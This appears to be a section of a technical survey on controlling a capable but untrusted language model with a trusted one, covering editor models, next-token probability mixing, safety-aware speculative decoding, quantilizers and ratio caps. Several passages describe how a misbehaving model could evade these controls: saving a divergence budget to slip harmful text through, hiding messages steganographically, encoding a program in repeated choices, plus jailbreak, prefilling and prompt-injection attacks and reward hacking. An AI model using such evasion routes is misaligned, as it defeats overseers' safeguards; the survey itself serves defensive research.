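There is good evidence that models behave differently when they are given someone else's text. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 300 false claims, first alone and then inside a routine task. GPT-5.1 corrected 96% of the claims when they stood alone but only 10% inside a task. The most robust model, Qwen3.5-Plus, fell from 99% to 80%. The tasks discouraged unsolicited comments, so an editor told to look for errors should do better. But internal measurements of one of the smaller models suggest that it still detected the errors it left in, so a test of an editor's knowledge can overstate how many errors it will correct.

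Wrong advice does more harm when it comes with a false rationale. In *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026), a model received wrong advice after answering borderline questions correctly. When the conversation showed only the model's earlier conclusion, a wrong note alone overturned about 8% of the correct answers, and a wrong note with a false rationale overturned about 31%. Restating the model's full reasoning reduced these figures to about 2% and 21%, but it also blocked some corrections when the first answer had been wrong.

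Zhang and Shrestha (2026), in *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, found the same effect with complete drafts. They paired 12 open-weight models and had each member of a pair revise the other's answers in maths, general knowledge, code and reasoning. After reading the stronger model's draft, the weaker model correctly answered only 17% of the questions that it could get right alone but the stronger model got wrong. Even the stronger model, when revising, kept only 40% of the answers that it alone had got right. Asking the reviser to commit to its own answer before judging the draft didn't help in a smaller test, partly because the reviser often skipped that step.

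### Between copying and rewriting

An editor that always returns the draft unchanged makes π equal to c, which preserves all of the capable model's ability and all of its unwanted behaviour. An editor that ignores the draft and writes its own answer makes π equal to the trusted policy. A persuasive draft then has no effect, but the capable model contributes nothing. Any useful editor falls between these extremes and has to let the draft influence its output.

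In *Aligner*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to correct another model's answers. They collected about 50,000 examples, each with a question, an answer from an open-weight model and a corrected answer. GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat and human annotators made the corrections according to written principles, and left an answer unchanged if it already met them. As a warm-up, the small model learned to copy answers. It then learned to produce the corrected answer from the question and the original answer. Ji and colleagues expected a small model to be enough because correcting an answer is easier than writing one from scratch.

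Before Aligner, Sean Welleck and colleagues trained a separate corrector that also worked on a larger model's output, according to *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026).

Ji and colleagues tested editors with 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters on drafts from 11 models, without retraining the editors for each model. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter editor's percentage improvements over the unedited answers on two sets of safety-related questions, BeaverTails and HarmfulQA.

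| Drafting model | Helpfulness, BeaverTails | Harmlessness, BeaverTails | Helpfulness, HarmfulQA | Harmlessness, HarmfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | +34.9% | +47.0% | +38.2% | +70.7% |
| GPT-4 | +18.6% | +25.8% | +16.3% | +28.0% |
| Llama2-70B-Chat | +5.2% | +2.4% | −6.6% | +4.1% |
| Average of all 11 | +27.6% | +21.2% | +16.1% | +26.4% |

Averaged across the two tests, helpfulness rose by 21.9% and harmlessness by 23.8%. The 68.9% figure for helpfulness in the paper's abstract is the average of two other tests, of empathy and reasoning. Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, improved the most. Llama2-70B-Chat already had extensive safety training, so the editor had little harm to remove, and it made the model's answers on HarmfulQA less helpful. GPT-4's answers did slightly worse on a truthfulness test with every size of editor.

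These gains are large for such a small model, but they are averages over ordinary drafts. The risk bound depends on the drafts most likely to get harmful content past the editor, and Ji and colleagues did not search for those.

They also found that adding or subtracting a particular pattern in the editor's internal activations smoothly adjusts how much it revises, from copying the draft outright to changing more than it usually would. An operator could use this to choose a level of revision between these extremes, though heavier revision is safer only if the editor's own writing is safer than the draft.

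### Correcting sentence by sentence, or harm by harm

Aligner's editor works on a finished answer, so it has to supply any ability that the answer needs and the draft lacks. In *Stream Aligner*, Lou, Ji and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce this dependence by having the editor correct each sentence before the large model continues from it. With a 2-billion-parameter editor and drafts from Llama2-70B-Chat, the largest improvements were 41.2% in helpfulness and 36.0% in harmlessness. An 8-billion-parameter editor improved Llama3-70B-Instruct's results in mathematics by 3.5%, and a 70-billion-parameter editor did little better after the same number of corrections. After many rounds, though, the answers became wordy and less helpful.

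Editing sentence by sentence also changes the risk bound. If the editor's risk is at most 1% per sentence, regardless of the draft and the preceding text, a 20-sentence answer could contain a harmful sentence up to 18% of the time. This bound does not cover harm that arises only when individually harmless sentences are combined.

Campbell, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs*, use a router to classify the draft and pick one of six specialized correctors, such as those for social bias and violence. If the router finds no harm, the system can return the draft unchanged. This protects good answers from needless editing, but any harm the router misses reaches the user uncorrected. The router's F1 score, which falls with both missed harms and false alarms, was above 80%, high enough to be useful for filtering but well below what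 a safety guarantee would need.

The router and correctors are adapters, small sets of extra weights that run on top of the capable model. This takes less compute than running a second model, because the adapters can reuse the computation that produced the draft. However, it also weakens the case for calling the editor trusted, because an editor built from the same weights may share the capable model's hidden flaws.

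### When editing makes good answers worse

An editor's effect on accuracy comes down to a simple balance, which Bui and Mai (2026), in *Who Should Verify?*, use to compare reviewers:

right answers after editing = right drafts + wrong drafts repaired − right drafts spoiled.

In one test, Haiku 5.5 drafted answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions and got 786 right. Two other models, which each scored 803 on their own, then revised the drafts.

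| Editor | Score alone | Repaired | Spoiled | Right after editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 803 | 98 | 122 | 762 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 803 | 93 | 66 | 813 |

Although the two models were equally good writers, GPT-5.4-mini's editing left 51 more correct answers than Haiku 4.5's. Haiku 4.5 repaired 5 more drafts but spoiled 56 more. Editing also gets harder to justify as the capable model improves, because there are fewer wrong drafts to repair and more right ones to spoil. Haiku 4.5 repaired 46% of the wrong drafts and spoiled 16% of the right ones. At those rates, it would help only if fewer than about 75% of the drafts were right to begin with. For GPT-5.4-mini, the break-even point is about 84%.

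Zhang and Shrestha's results fit this pattern. When the weaker model revised the stronger one's answers, accuracy fell significantly in 22 of the 48 pairs and rose significantly in 8. Accuracy fell by 1.6 percentage points on average and by 12 points in the worst case, when Llama-3.2-3B revised Qwen3-8B's code. Revision most often did harm when the models were far apart in ability, as they usually are when the editor is a trusted model. In closely matched pairs, success depended on whether the weaker model left good answers alone. On questions that only the stronger model could answer, the weaker one kept the stronger model's answer 92% of the time in the close pairs that improved and 72% of the time in those that got worse.

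Newer and much stronger models can do the same damage. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang et al., 2026), GPT-5.5 revised Claude Opus 4.7's solutions to 116 programming problems. The share that passed the tests fell from 91.4% to 82.8%, because GPT-5.5 fixed 3 programs and broke 13. When Opus revised GPT-5.5's solutions, the pass rate rose from 71.6% to 89.7%, still slightly below Opus's score alone. Neither reviser could run the code, and one with access to tests would probably break fewer working programs.

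Part of the explanation is that models tend to replace a draft's choices with their own usual ones. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model revisers on tasks such as guessing the star rating that went with a film review. The models pulled answers towards their own typical ratings, which helped when the first answer was poor and hurt when it was as good as theirs or better. Most of the models date from 2024, although two from the GPT-5 series showed a similar pattern. Human revisers improved the models' answers or did no net harm, even where the models' first attempts had been more accurate than the humans' own. A person may therefore be a better trusted editor than a weak model, but would cost far more.

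Even a trusted model with good judgement can damage a draft, because rewriting a long document means reproducing all the parts it didn't mean to change. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) asked 19 models to make an edit and then reverse it, ten times over, in documents from 52 professional fields. A perfect editor would end up with the original. The three best models had lost 3% to 6% of the content after the first round and about a quarter after all ten. Python code was the exception, and 17 of the 19 models preserved it fully. The edits were complicated, such as splitting a ledger into several files and merging it again, so a light correction should lose less.

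Training can teach a model to make fewer unnecessary edits. Zhang and Shrestha only prompted general-purpose models, whereas Aligner was first trained to copy, and this warm-up improved its final results. *When Should Diffusion Language Models Reconsider Their Commitments?* (2026) reports a related experiment on a model that revises its own tokens as it writes. When trained to keep correct tokens, the model reached 44% accuracy. A version without that training made nearly twice as many changes and scored under 8%.

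Another way to avoid spoiling drafts is to choose between two answers. Zhang and Shrestha had both models answer independently and trained a small classifier to pick one. This was 1.2 points more accurate than the stronger model alone and cheaper than revision. But it is a hard switch, so when the classifier picks the capable model's answer, every fault in that answer remains.

### Faults the editor doesn't recognise

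An editor that changes only what looks wrong to it will leave in any fault it can't recognize. If the capable model writes a program with a security hole too subtle for the editor to find, a light edit leaves the hole in place. Separating the work into stages doesn't remove this limit. *FactCorrector* (2026) describes a common design in which a critic comments on the draft and a second model rewrites it in response. If the critic misses a fault, the second model gets no comment about it. The problem is worst on hard tasks, where the capable model is most useful and the trusted model is least able to check its work.

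Even a perfect inspector would miss some content. Theoretical results in cryptography show that a writer can hide a message in ordinary-looking text so that no one without the key can find it by inspecting the text. Messages hidden in the pixels of an image pose the same problem.

An editor may still destroy a hidden message without finding it. If the message depends on exact wording, rewording every sentence will probably scramble it. But the editor would have to do this even when nothing seems wrong, which would damage good drafts. Rewording also doesn't help when the harm lies in the meaning, since a faithful paraphrase of a dangerous drug dose still gives the same dose.

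## Mixing the next-token probabilities of two models

A trusted editor works on text that the capable model has already written. Two models can also write a reply together, one token at a time. At each step, the software combines their probabilities for the next token, draws a token from the result, and adds it to the text that both models continue from. The operator needs access to both models' probabilities, and the simplest methods work only if both models divide text into the same tokens.

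### Averaging probabilities or their logarithms

Write τ for the trusted policy, c for the capable one and w for the trusted policy's weight. The two basic mixtures are

linear: π(y) = w τ(y) + (1 − w) c(y)

geometric: π(y) = τ(y)^w c(y)^(1−w) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The geometric mixture averages the logarithms of the probabilities, because taking logarithms turns the powers into weights.

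Suppose a story so far ends with "She opened the", and the capable model has memorised a protected novel in which the next word is "casket". With equal weights on the two models, the mixtures are as follows.

| Next word | Capable | Trusted | Linear | Geometric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| casket | 90% | 0.1% | 45% | 10% |
| door | 9.9% | 60% | 35% | 83% |
| window | 0.1% | 39.9% | 20% | 7% |

In the linear mixture, a word stays likely if either model gives it a high probability. "Casket" keeps at least half of the probability the capable model gives it, however unlikely it is under the trusted one. In the geometric mixture, a very low probability under either model makes a word unlikely, so most of the probability goes to "door". The KL divergence from the trusted model is 2.4 nats for the linear mixture and 0.6 for the geometric one.

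The geometric mixture is therefore better at suppressing words that the trusted model would rarely write, though some of those words are good. The linear mixture is better at introducing a word that the capable model would leave out, such as the first word of a refusal.

Language models first compute raw scores called logits, which the software converts into probabilities. Averaging two models' logits gives the geometric mixture. DExperts, which Alisa Liu and colleagues published in 2021, was an early method of combining logits. It takes a base model's logits, adds those of an "expert" model trained on desirable text, and subtracts those of an "anti-expert" trained on undesirable text. Methods of this type offer no theoretical guarantee, as He and colleagues point out in presenting Anchored Decoding, which is meant to provide one.

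### How Anchored Decoding sets the weight

Two models usually give similar probabilities at most tokens and very different ones at a few, but a fixed weight mixes them in the same proportion at every token. Anchored Decoding instead sets a fixed limit on how far the mixture can move from the trusted model and recalculates the weight at each token.

Ideally, the method would consider all possible replies and find the distribution closest to the capable model's that stays within K nats of the trusted model's. There are far too many replies for this, so He and colleagues solve a smaller problem at each token t:

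minimise KL(π‖c), subject to KL(π‖τ) ≤ k_t,

where k_t is the budget for that token. The standard approach is to put a price λ on each nat of distance from the trusted model and minimise KL(π‖c) + λ KL(π‖τ). Setting the derivative to zero gives, for every token y,

(1 + λ) ln π(y) = ln c(y) + λ ln τ(y) + constant.

Dividing by 1 + λ and exponentiating gives the geometric mixture, with weight λ/(1 + λ) on the trusted model. A geometric mixture is therefore closer to the capable model than any other distribution within the budget.

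The software uses only the trusted model if the budget is zero, and only the capable model if that model's distribution is already within the budget. Otherwise, it runs a numerical search of at most 20 main steps to find the weight that uses up the budget. There is exactly one such weight, because the mixture's distance from the trusted model rises steadily with the capable model's weight.

| Budget for this token | Capable model's weight | casket | door | window |
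|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 23% | 1% | 79% | 20% |
| 1.5 nats | 63% | 26% | 70% | 3% |
| 5.94 nats or more | 100% | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% |

### Saved budget and suspicious prompts

The operator chooses an average budget of k nats per token and a maximum length of T tokens, for a total budget of K = kT nats. By the chain rule, the whole reply stays within this budget as long as the steps together use no more than K nats.

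Giving every token the same budget would waste most of it, since the two models often nearly agree. Anchored Decoding therefore carries unused budget forward. The budget for token t is

k_t = max(0, tk − nats already spent − prompt debt).

If k is 1.5 and the first three tokens use 0.2 nats each, the fourth can use 6 − 0.6 = 5.4 nats. If "casket" were a candidate for that token, its probability could reach about 84%.

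The prompt debt reduces the budget when the prompt looks memorised. For each prompt token, the software compares the two models' probabilities. A much higher probability under the capable model suggests that this model was trained on the text. The debt is the average of the five largest log ratios, counting negative ones as zero. With a debt of 6 nats and k = 1.5, the trusted model generates the first four tokens alone.

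He and colleagues added the debt because they found that copying usually starts near the beginning of a continuation. Without the debt, the trade-off between copying and usefulness was slightly but consistently worse. Averaging all the values in the prompt also gave worse results than using the five largest, because a few very predictable words are better evidence of memorisation than a modest difference across the whole prompt.

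### Results for six pairs of models

He et al. combined two trusted models, TinyComma 1.8B and Comma 7B, with three capable ones. They prompted each pair with passages from 16 copyrighted novels and measured in six ways how closely the output matched the real continuation. They calculated how much of the gap in copying between the capable and trusted models each method closed.

To measure usefulness, they had a language model grade the fluency of the continuations from 1 to 5. They also asked for short biographies and checked each claim against web search results. The table gives the best scores among settings that closed at least 75% of the copying gap. "Accuracy" is the share of claims that the search results supported.

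| Trusted model | Capable model | Accuracy, trusted alone | Accuracy, mixed | Fluency, trusted alone | Fluency, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyComma 1.8B | Llama 3.1 70B | 9% | 53% | 3.0 | 4.02 |
| Comma 7B | Llama 3.1 70B | 16% | 52% | 4.1 | 4.23 |
| TinyComma 1.8B | Qwen 2.5 72B | 9% | 48% | 3.0 | 4.27 |
| Comma 7B | Qwen 2.5 72B | 16% | 49% | 4.1 | 4.30 |
| TinyComma 1.8B | Llama 4 Scout | 9% | 56% | 3.0 | 4.43 |
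| Comma 7B | Llama 4 Scout | 16% | 56% | 4.1 | 4.46 |

According to the abstract, this closes "up to 75%" of the copying gap while keeping fluency and accuracy close to the capable model's. At this level of protection, Anchored Decoding scored highest on both measures for every pair. For TinyComma with Llama 3.1, the strongest competitor was TokenSwap, which takes the probabilities of common words such as "the" and "of" from the smaller model. TokenSwap reached 44% accuracy and a fluency of 3.77.

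The slowdown of only about 1.1 times is for TinyComma and Llama 3.1 70B, which use the same tokens. In each of the other five pairs, the two models divide text differently, so He and colleagues mixed their predictions one byte at a time, which is roughly one letter in English. Generating byte by byte with TinyComma and Llama 3.1 took 1.5 times as long as with Llama alone. Calculating the prompt debt also raised the wait for the first byte from about 0.2 seconds to 3.6.

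The experiments also compared the geometric mixture with two hard switches. One took each token from the capable model if that model's distribution was within the budget, and from the trusted model otherwise. The other had the trusted model write the opening and the capable model write the rest. Both gave a worse trade-off between copying and usefulness than the mixture. This is good evidence for soft blending in this setting, where the capable model is merely prone to copying.

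### How much the guarantee excludes

The proven limit of K nats holds for every prompt, but whether it prevents copying depends on K. By the rare-event bound, a total budget of K nats allows any output to become certain if its probability under the trusted model is at least e^−K. He and colleagues tried budgets from 0.1 to 20 nats per token, with replies of up to 200 tokens.

| Budget per token | Total over 200 tokens | Outputs that may become certain |
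|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 20 nats | Any with a trusted probability above about 1 in 500 million |
| 1.5 nats | 300 nats | Any with a trusted probability above about 10^−130 |
| 20 nats | 4,000 nats | Any with a trusted probability above about 10^−1,737 |

The setting of 1.5 nats closed at least 75% of the copying gap for TinyComma with Llama 3.1. A limit of 10^−130 can have an effect because a long passage can be that improbable. Suppose the trusted model gives each token of a protected passage a probability of 5%, or about 3 nats per token. A 200-token passage then comes to about 600 nats. A budget of 300 nats limits the chance of reproducing all of it to about 50%, and a budget of 20 nats to about 3.4%.

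Shorter passages have less protection. With a budget of 1.5 nats per token, the mixture could use none of its budget for 100 tokens, have 150 nats left over, and then copy the next 100 tokens of the novel with certainty. Most harmful content is much shorter than a page of a novel. The guarantee is weaker still for the byte-level versions, which used the same range of budgets for up to 800 steps, so a budget of 1.5 nats per byte comes to 1,200 nats in total.

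The mixture copied far less in the experiments than the bound allows. One reason is that memorised text produces the kind of disagreement between the models that uses up the budget. When the capable model reproduces a memorised passage, it gives nearly all its probability to one word, to which the trusted model often gives a low probability. He and colleagues compared prompts from novels, biographies and recent amateur stories, and found that the largest differences between the models were most common for the novels.

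An example from Donna Tartt's novel *The Goldfinch* suggests that the prompt debt can also matter. The capable model recited the continuation almost word for word at first, and so did the mixture at 15 nats per token. At every budget from 1 to 10 nats per token, the mixture wrote something original. Each of these replies began with a full stop, as the trusted model's reply did, where Tartt's sentence continues. The debt probably forced the full stop, and the capable model then had a different text to continue. Even with a budget of 1,000 nats for the 100-token reply, the mixture didn't return to the novel's text.

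He and colleagues designed the method for models that memorise text by accident. A capable model that was trying to get harmful text past the limit could save its budget for that text. At 1.5 nats per token, it could imitate the trusted model for 150 tokens and then use 300 nats on the last 50. That is enough to make a passage certain even if the trusted model gives each token in the passage a probability of only 0.25%. The low copying rates in the experiments are therefore weak evidence about deliberate misbehaviour.

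### Why the first few tokens matter so much

Safety training also depends heavily on how a reply begins. A chat model usually refuses after starting with "I cannot" and often complies after starting with "Sure". *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in systems that use a small model to speed up a large one.

In speculative decoding, the small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once, which is faster than having the large model write them one by one. The standard check leaves the large model's output probabilities unchanged. Relaxed checks accept more of the small model's tokens to save time. In this study, the large model is the safer of the two, so the unwanted behaviour comes from the small model.

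Zhang and colleagues tested six relaxed checks and measured how much of the large model's advantage over the small one remained. When Qwen3-0.6B drafted for Qwen3-8B, about 90% of the advantage remained in maths and coding, but only about 74% in resisting jailbreaks and prompt injections (malicious instructions placed in the material a model reads).

They explain the difference with a bound:

change in average score ≤ Σ D_t × S_t, summed over token positions t.

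D_t is one minus the overlap between the large model's next-token probabilities and those of the combined system. S_t is the task's sensitivity at position t, the largest difference the choice of token there can make to the expected final score. It was estimated by trying several likely tokens at one position, having the large model complete the reply from each, and comparing the average scores. In the attack tests, sensitivity was concentrated in the first few tokens. In maths and coding it was spread across the whole answer, since a mistake at any step can spoil the result.

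Strict control of the first few tokens appears to be enough to restore much of the safety, with little effect on maths, coding or speed. Restoring the standard check for the first token raised the surviving advantage against jailbreaks by 27 percentage points for the Qwen pair. For a pair of Llama models, restoring it for the first token added 4 points, and restoring it for the first four added 32. The surviving advantage in maths and coding changed by less than 5 points on average, and speed hardly changed.

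An attacker who knows about the strict opening might delay the harmful part. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 200 prompt injections that told the model to repeat the original question first. With the standard check on the first 12 tokens, the attacks succeeded 39.5% of the time against the Qwen pair, compared with 58.5% under relaxed checks alone and 37.5% against the large model by itself. The strict opening still helped, probably because it began the reply in a way that the small model's later tokens fitted less well.

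This doesn't show that the first tokens are enough to control a capable but untrustworthy model. A program with a hidden security hole can begin exactly like a safe one, and the harmful choice may come hundreds of tokens later.

### Switching between mixing and handing over

In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of a harmful answer and has the model continue. SafeDecoding, a 2024 method that mixes two models' probabilities for only the first few tokens, gave almost no protection against this attack. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (Wang, Zhu and Cheng, 2025) reports that when the attacker supplied ten tokens, the attack succeeded against Llama2-7b 33.9% of the time with SafeDecoding and 33.0% without it.

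Wang and colleagues used TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, as the trusted policy and trained it to stop and refuse even after a harmful opening. When they mixed it with Llama2-13b at a fixed weight, a high weight on TinyLlama severely damaged performance in maths, and a low one left the attacks effective. They therefore made the method switch between two kinds of mixture.

TinyLlama drafts tokens, as in speculative decoding. The software records the share of tokens in each block that TinyLlama drafted and the mixture accepted. A high share suggests that the models agree and the request is harmless. A low share suggests that the capable model is complying while TinyLlama is drafting a refusal. The threshold for this share changes as the reply gets longer, because the two models' predictions become more alike as they share more text.

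The next token must come from the intersection of the two models' lists of likely tokens while agreement is high, but can come from the union when agreement is low. For example, suppose the capable model's likeliest tokens are "Sure" and "First", and the trusted model's are "Sorry" and "First". The intersection contains only "First", so the reply can begin with "Sorry" only if the method uses the union. To protect performance on harmless requests, the method uses the capable model's own list whenever the intersection contains none of that model's top few choices.

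The software then uses a linear mixture to score the tokens on the chosen list. For the Llama models, the trusted model's starting weight is 0.3 for the intersection and 0.8 for the union. Vicuna-7b, which has weaker safety training, needed a weight of 2 for the union. A weight above 1 moves the scores past the trusted model's scores, away from the capable model's.

The table gives results for harmful openings of 20 tokens and for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

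| Capable model | Attack success, alone | Attack success, combined | Maths score, alone | Maths score, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b | 34.2% | 5.8% | 15.9% | 13.7% |
| Llama2-13b | 32.4% | 5.5% | 32.3% | 26.5% |
| Vicuna-7b | 68.8% | 10.3% | 24.6% | 22.4% |

Unlike most safeguards, this one also cut the time per token, by 8% to 29% compared with the capable model alone, because TinyLlama wrote some of the drafts. Llama2-7b wrongly refused 20.8% of harmless but sensitive requests, compared with 20.0% without the safeguard. The main drawback was in maths, where Llama2-13b's score fell by nearly a fifth. These capable models date from 2023 and are weak by current standards, so the loss could be larger for a model that solves much harder problems than its trusted partner can.

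*SafeThinker* (Fang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of this loss by using a trusted policy that is as capable as the original model. This policy is a "twin", a copy of the original model fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests, including after a harmful opening. The training data also include the original model's answers to harmless requests, which help the twin keep its general abilities.

A small classifier first sorts each request. Clearly harmful requests get a fixed refusal, and the twin alone answers those that seem harmless. For uncertain requests, the software compares the probabilities that the two models give to their shared likely tokens at each step. If these are similar enough, it mixes the two models' probabilities linearly. Otherwise, it uses the twin's most likely token as the next one.

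Five kinds of jailbreak succeeded 7% to 23% of the time against Llama-3-8B-Instruct without a defence, and at most 0.2% of the time with SafeThinker. Against Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they succeeded 28% to 85% of the time without a defence. With SafeThinker, three of them never succeeded, and the other two succeeded 0.7% and 9.4% of the time. The Llama model's maths score was almost unchanged, falling from 72.3% to 72.2%, but its score for writing database queries fell from 97.0% to 92.9%. The Qwen model lost one point on database queries and gained one in maths.

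Fang and colleagues also tested parts of the system separately on the Llama model. DeepInception is a jailbreak that hides a harmful request inside layers of fiction.

| System | Success of 20-token harmful openings | Success of DeepInception |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 78.8% | 23.0% |
| Twin alone | 0.6% | 6.6% |
| Mixing and handing over, for every request | 7.9% | 0% |
| Full SafeThinker | 5.5% | 0% |

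Against harmful openings, the twin did better alone than as part of the full system, probably because mixing lets the original model influence every token on which the two seem to agree. The full system did better against DeepInception, so handing over completely to the twin isn't always safer. The twin started with the original model's weights and was trained further to refuse harmful requests but otherwise answer as the original does. It may therefore share any hidden fault that this training didn't address.

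### When ignorance looks like danger

All these methods treat disagreement between the models as a warning sign. But a capable model also disagrees with a weak one when it has learned something the weak one hasn't. He et al. acknowledge that the signal they use to detect memorised novels also appears when the capable model reproduces an obscure fact.

One example is a biography of the South Korean singer IU. TinyComma alone described IU as an American man and a member of the Black Eyed Peas. With a budget of 0.5 nats per token, the mixture wrote that she was born in Los Angeles. With 1 nat, it correctly called her South Korean, and with 2 nats it gave the same answer as Llama 3.1 70B. At the low budgets, the constraint suppressed a correct answer because the trusted model assigned more probability to something else.

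Across the full set of biographies, accuracy about well-known people recovered quickly as the budget increased. Accuracy about rarely mentioned people recovered more slowly and levelled off at a lower point, partly because Llama was unreliable about them. An average accuracy score can therefore hide a much larger loss on specialised subjects, which are often the reason for using a capable model.

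Differences in style may cause similar problems. Against some jailbreaks of Vicuna, Wang and colleagues' method did slightly worse than SafeDecoding, possibly because TinyLlama and Vicuna write so differently. Disagreement is a less useful warning sign if the two models would word even a harmless answer differently.

A stronger trusted model should make fewer false alarms, and He and colleagues report that stronger trusted models reduce the loss of usefulness. But in their six pairs, replacing TinyComma with the larger Comma 7B improved fluency only slightly and changed accuracy by no more than one percentage point. The more a trusted model resembles the capable one, the more likely it is to share its faults, and shared faults produce no disagreement. For example, a protected quotation may appear in openly licensed blog posts. If both models have memorised it, their probabilities are nearly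 the same, and the mixture can reproduce it without using any of its budget.

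## Capping how much likelier any output can become

Anchored Decoding limits only an average over outputs, whereas a ratio cap limits every output separately. If π(y) is at most r τ(y) for each output y, then adding this up over any set B of bad outputs gives

π(B) ≤ r τ(B).

This bound holds for every set of outputs, so nobody has to know which outputs B contains. Suppose the trusted model writes a program with a hidden security hole once in 10,000 attempts. Under a cap of 10, the combined system does so at most once in 1,000, even if no reviewer could find the hole. Masks and editors can't provide this guarantee, because someone or something has to recognise the harm before they can remove it.

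Only a ratio cap guarantees that every set of outputs stays within r times its trusted probability. A single output is also a set, so any method with this guarantee must keep each output within r times its trusted probability.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed an agent called a quantilizer that caps how much likelier any output can become. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction f of the trusted policy's actions, ranked by score, whereas an ordinary maximiser picks the highest-scoring action. The "top 10%" means the highest-scoring actions that together make up 10% of the trusted policy's probability.

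Each action in the top fraction gets probability τ(y)/f, and all others get zero. If h(y) is the harm an action does, and is never negative, then

π(y) ≤ τ(y)/f for every action y, so

Σ π(y) h(y) ≤ (1/f) Σ τ(y) h(y).

Expected harm is therefore at most 1/f times the trusted policy's.

Suppose a trading system uses the habits of human traders as its trusted policy and scores each plan by its profit.

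| Plan | Probability under the trusted policy | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Savings account | 50% | 2 |
| Index fund | 40% | 5 |
| Undervalued shares | 9.9% | 8 |
| Market manipulation | 0.1% | 100 |

With f = 10%, the quantilizer chooses between the last two plans. It buys undervalued shares 99% of the time and manipulates the market 1% of the time, ten times as often as the traders do. The harm reaches the bound exactly because the harmful plan has the highest score. If manipulation had the lowest score, the quantilizer would never choose it.

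| Fraction f | Chance of manipulation | Average honest profit |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the trusted policy) | 0.1% | 3.8 |
| 10% | 1% | 7.9 |
| 1% | 10% | 7.2 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 0 |

Reducing f to 10% doubles the honest profit. Below that, the score keeps rising but the honest profit falls, because the extra score comes from manipulation. In general, if the score overestimates the true value by an average of d under the trusted policy, the average overestimate under the quantilizer is at most d/f. Here d is 0.1 points, so at f = 1% up to 10 points of the average score of 17.2 may be overestimation.

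For a given cap, no policy has a higher average score than a quantilizer, because a quantilizer gives the top-scoring actions as much probability as the cap allows until no probability is left.

Best-of-N sampling, a common method related to the quantilizer, draws N outputs from τ and keeps the one with the highest score. An output y can be kept only if it is drawn at least once, so its probability is at most N τ(y), a ratio cap of N. But as N grows, the top output's score is increasingly likely to be an overestimate. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) measured this in models that turn images and instructions into robot actions. In one test with 75 candidates, always taking the top score led to safe completion of 48.7% of tasks and violations in 7.8%. Choosing at random with a preference for high scores led to 53.0% and 5.2%.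 The model without any selection did worse than both, at 43.8% and 10.3%.

Quantilizers depend heavily on the trusted policy. Ryan Carey's *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (2019) concludes that quantilizers have the best guaranteed performance when human demonstrations are good enough and the score errs by overestimating. If the score underestimates performance, either pure imitation or pure maximisation has the better guarantee. Carey's post *when to use quantilization* defends the assumption behind the favourable case. He argues that teachers may forget some possible failures when they write a reward, but shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves.

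MIRI also warns that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results. If the traders' usual plans do great harm and equally great good, a 10% quantilizer could multiply the harm by ten without keeping the good.

The cap is also weaker over repeated decisions, because the factors multiply. Two separate decisions with f = 12.5% can make a harmful pair of actions 64 times as likely, whereas treating the pair as one decision would keep the factor at 8. In an extreme case, a system might buy or sell one share every minute, with a coin toss as its trusted policy. A cap of 2 would let it choose either action with certainty. After a million minutes, its trades could encode any computer program a million bits long, and a machine that recorded the trades might run it.

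### Near access-freeness

Vyas and colleagues applied a ratio cap to copyright in 2023. Their trusted policy for each protected work is a model trained without access to that work. A model is "k-near access-free" if, for every protected work, no output is more than 2^k times as likely as under that work's trusted policy. k is measured in bits, and each additional bit doubles the allowed ratio.

Training a separate model for every work would take far too much computation, so they split the training data in half and train one model on each half. If each work appears only once in the data, at least one of the two models has never seen it. The combined model is

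π(y) = min(q₁(y), q₂(y)) / Z,

where q₁ and q₂ are the two models and Z is their overlap. The smaller probability can't exceed either model's own, so no output is more than 1/Z times as likely as under the model that never saw the work.

Suppose each model reproduces a novel from its own half of the data 50% of the time, and the two models otherwise behave identically. The combined model never reproduces either novel, even if nobody knows which model is safe for which novel, and the cap is only 2.

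Vyas and colleagues also describe a method that suits a capable model c and a trusted model τ. It draws a complete output from the capable model, returns it with probability

min(1, 2^k τ(y) / c(y)),

and otherwise draws again. If a fraction ν of draws pass, the ratio cap is 2^k/ν.

They tested a similar method, with a hard threshold, on a model that generates small images. To make the model memorise two images, they added copies of them until the copies made up about 2% of the training data. The filter rejected 3.5% of the model's images, and none of 2,000 images that passed was a copy. The threshold was 500 bits, so the proof allows an image to become about 2^501 times likelier. They argue that this could still rule out exact copies, because they estimate that a typical image has a probability of around 2^−7680. A near copy could be much likelier than that.

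Aloni Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that near access-freeness can permit word-for-word copying. One of his proofs uses a prompt that contains only a work's ideas, which copyright doesn't protect. Suppose the model trained on a book always outputs it when given a plot summary, and the other model has a one-in-a-trillion chance of writing the same text. The book is the only output that both models might produce, so dividing by Z raises its probability to 1. The ratio is still at most 1/Z, but in this case 1/Z is a trillion.

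Cohen's other proof keeps k fixed and uses many prompts. Each reply can reveal up to k bits of the training data, so a user who sends enough prompts can reconstruct all of it. He still thinks near access-freeness may give useful protection in many natural settings.

### How Consensus Sampling works

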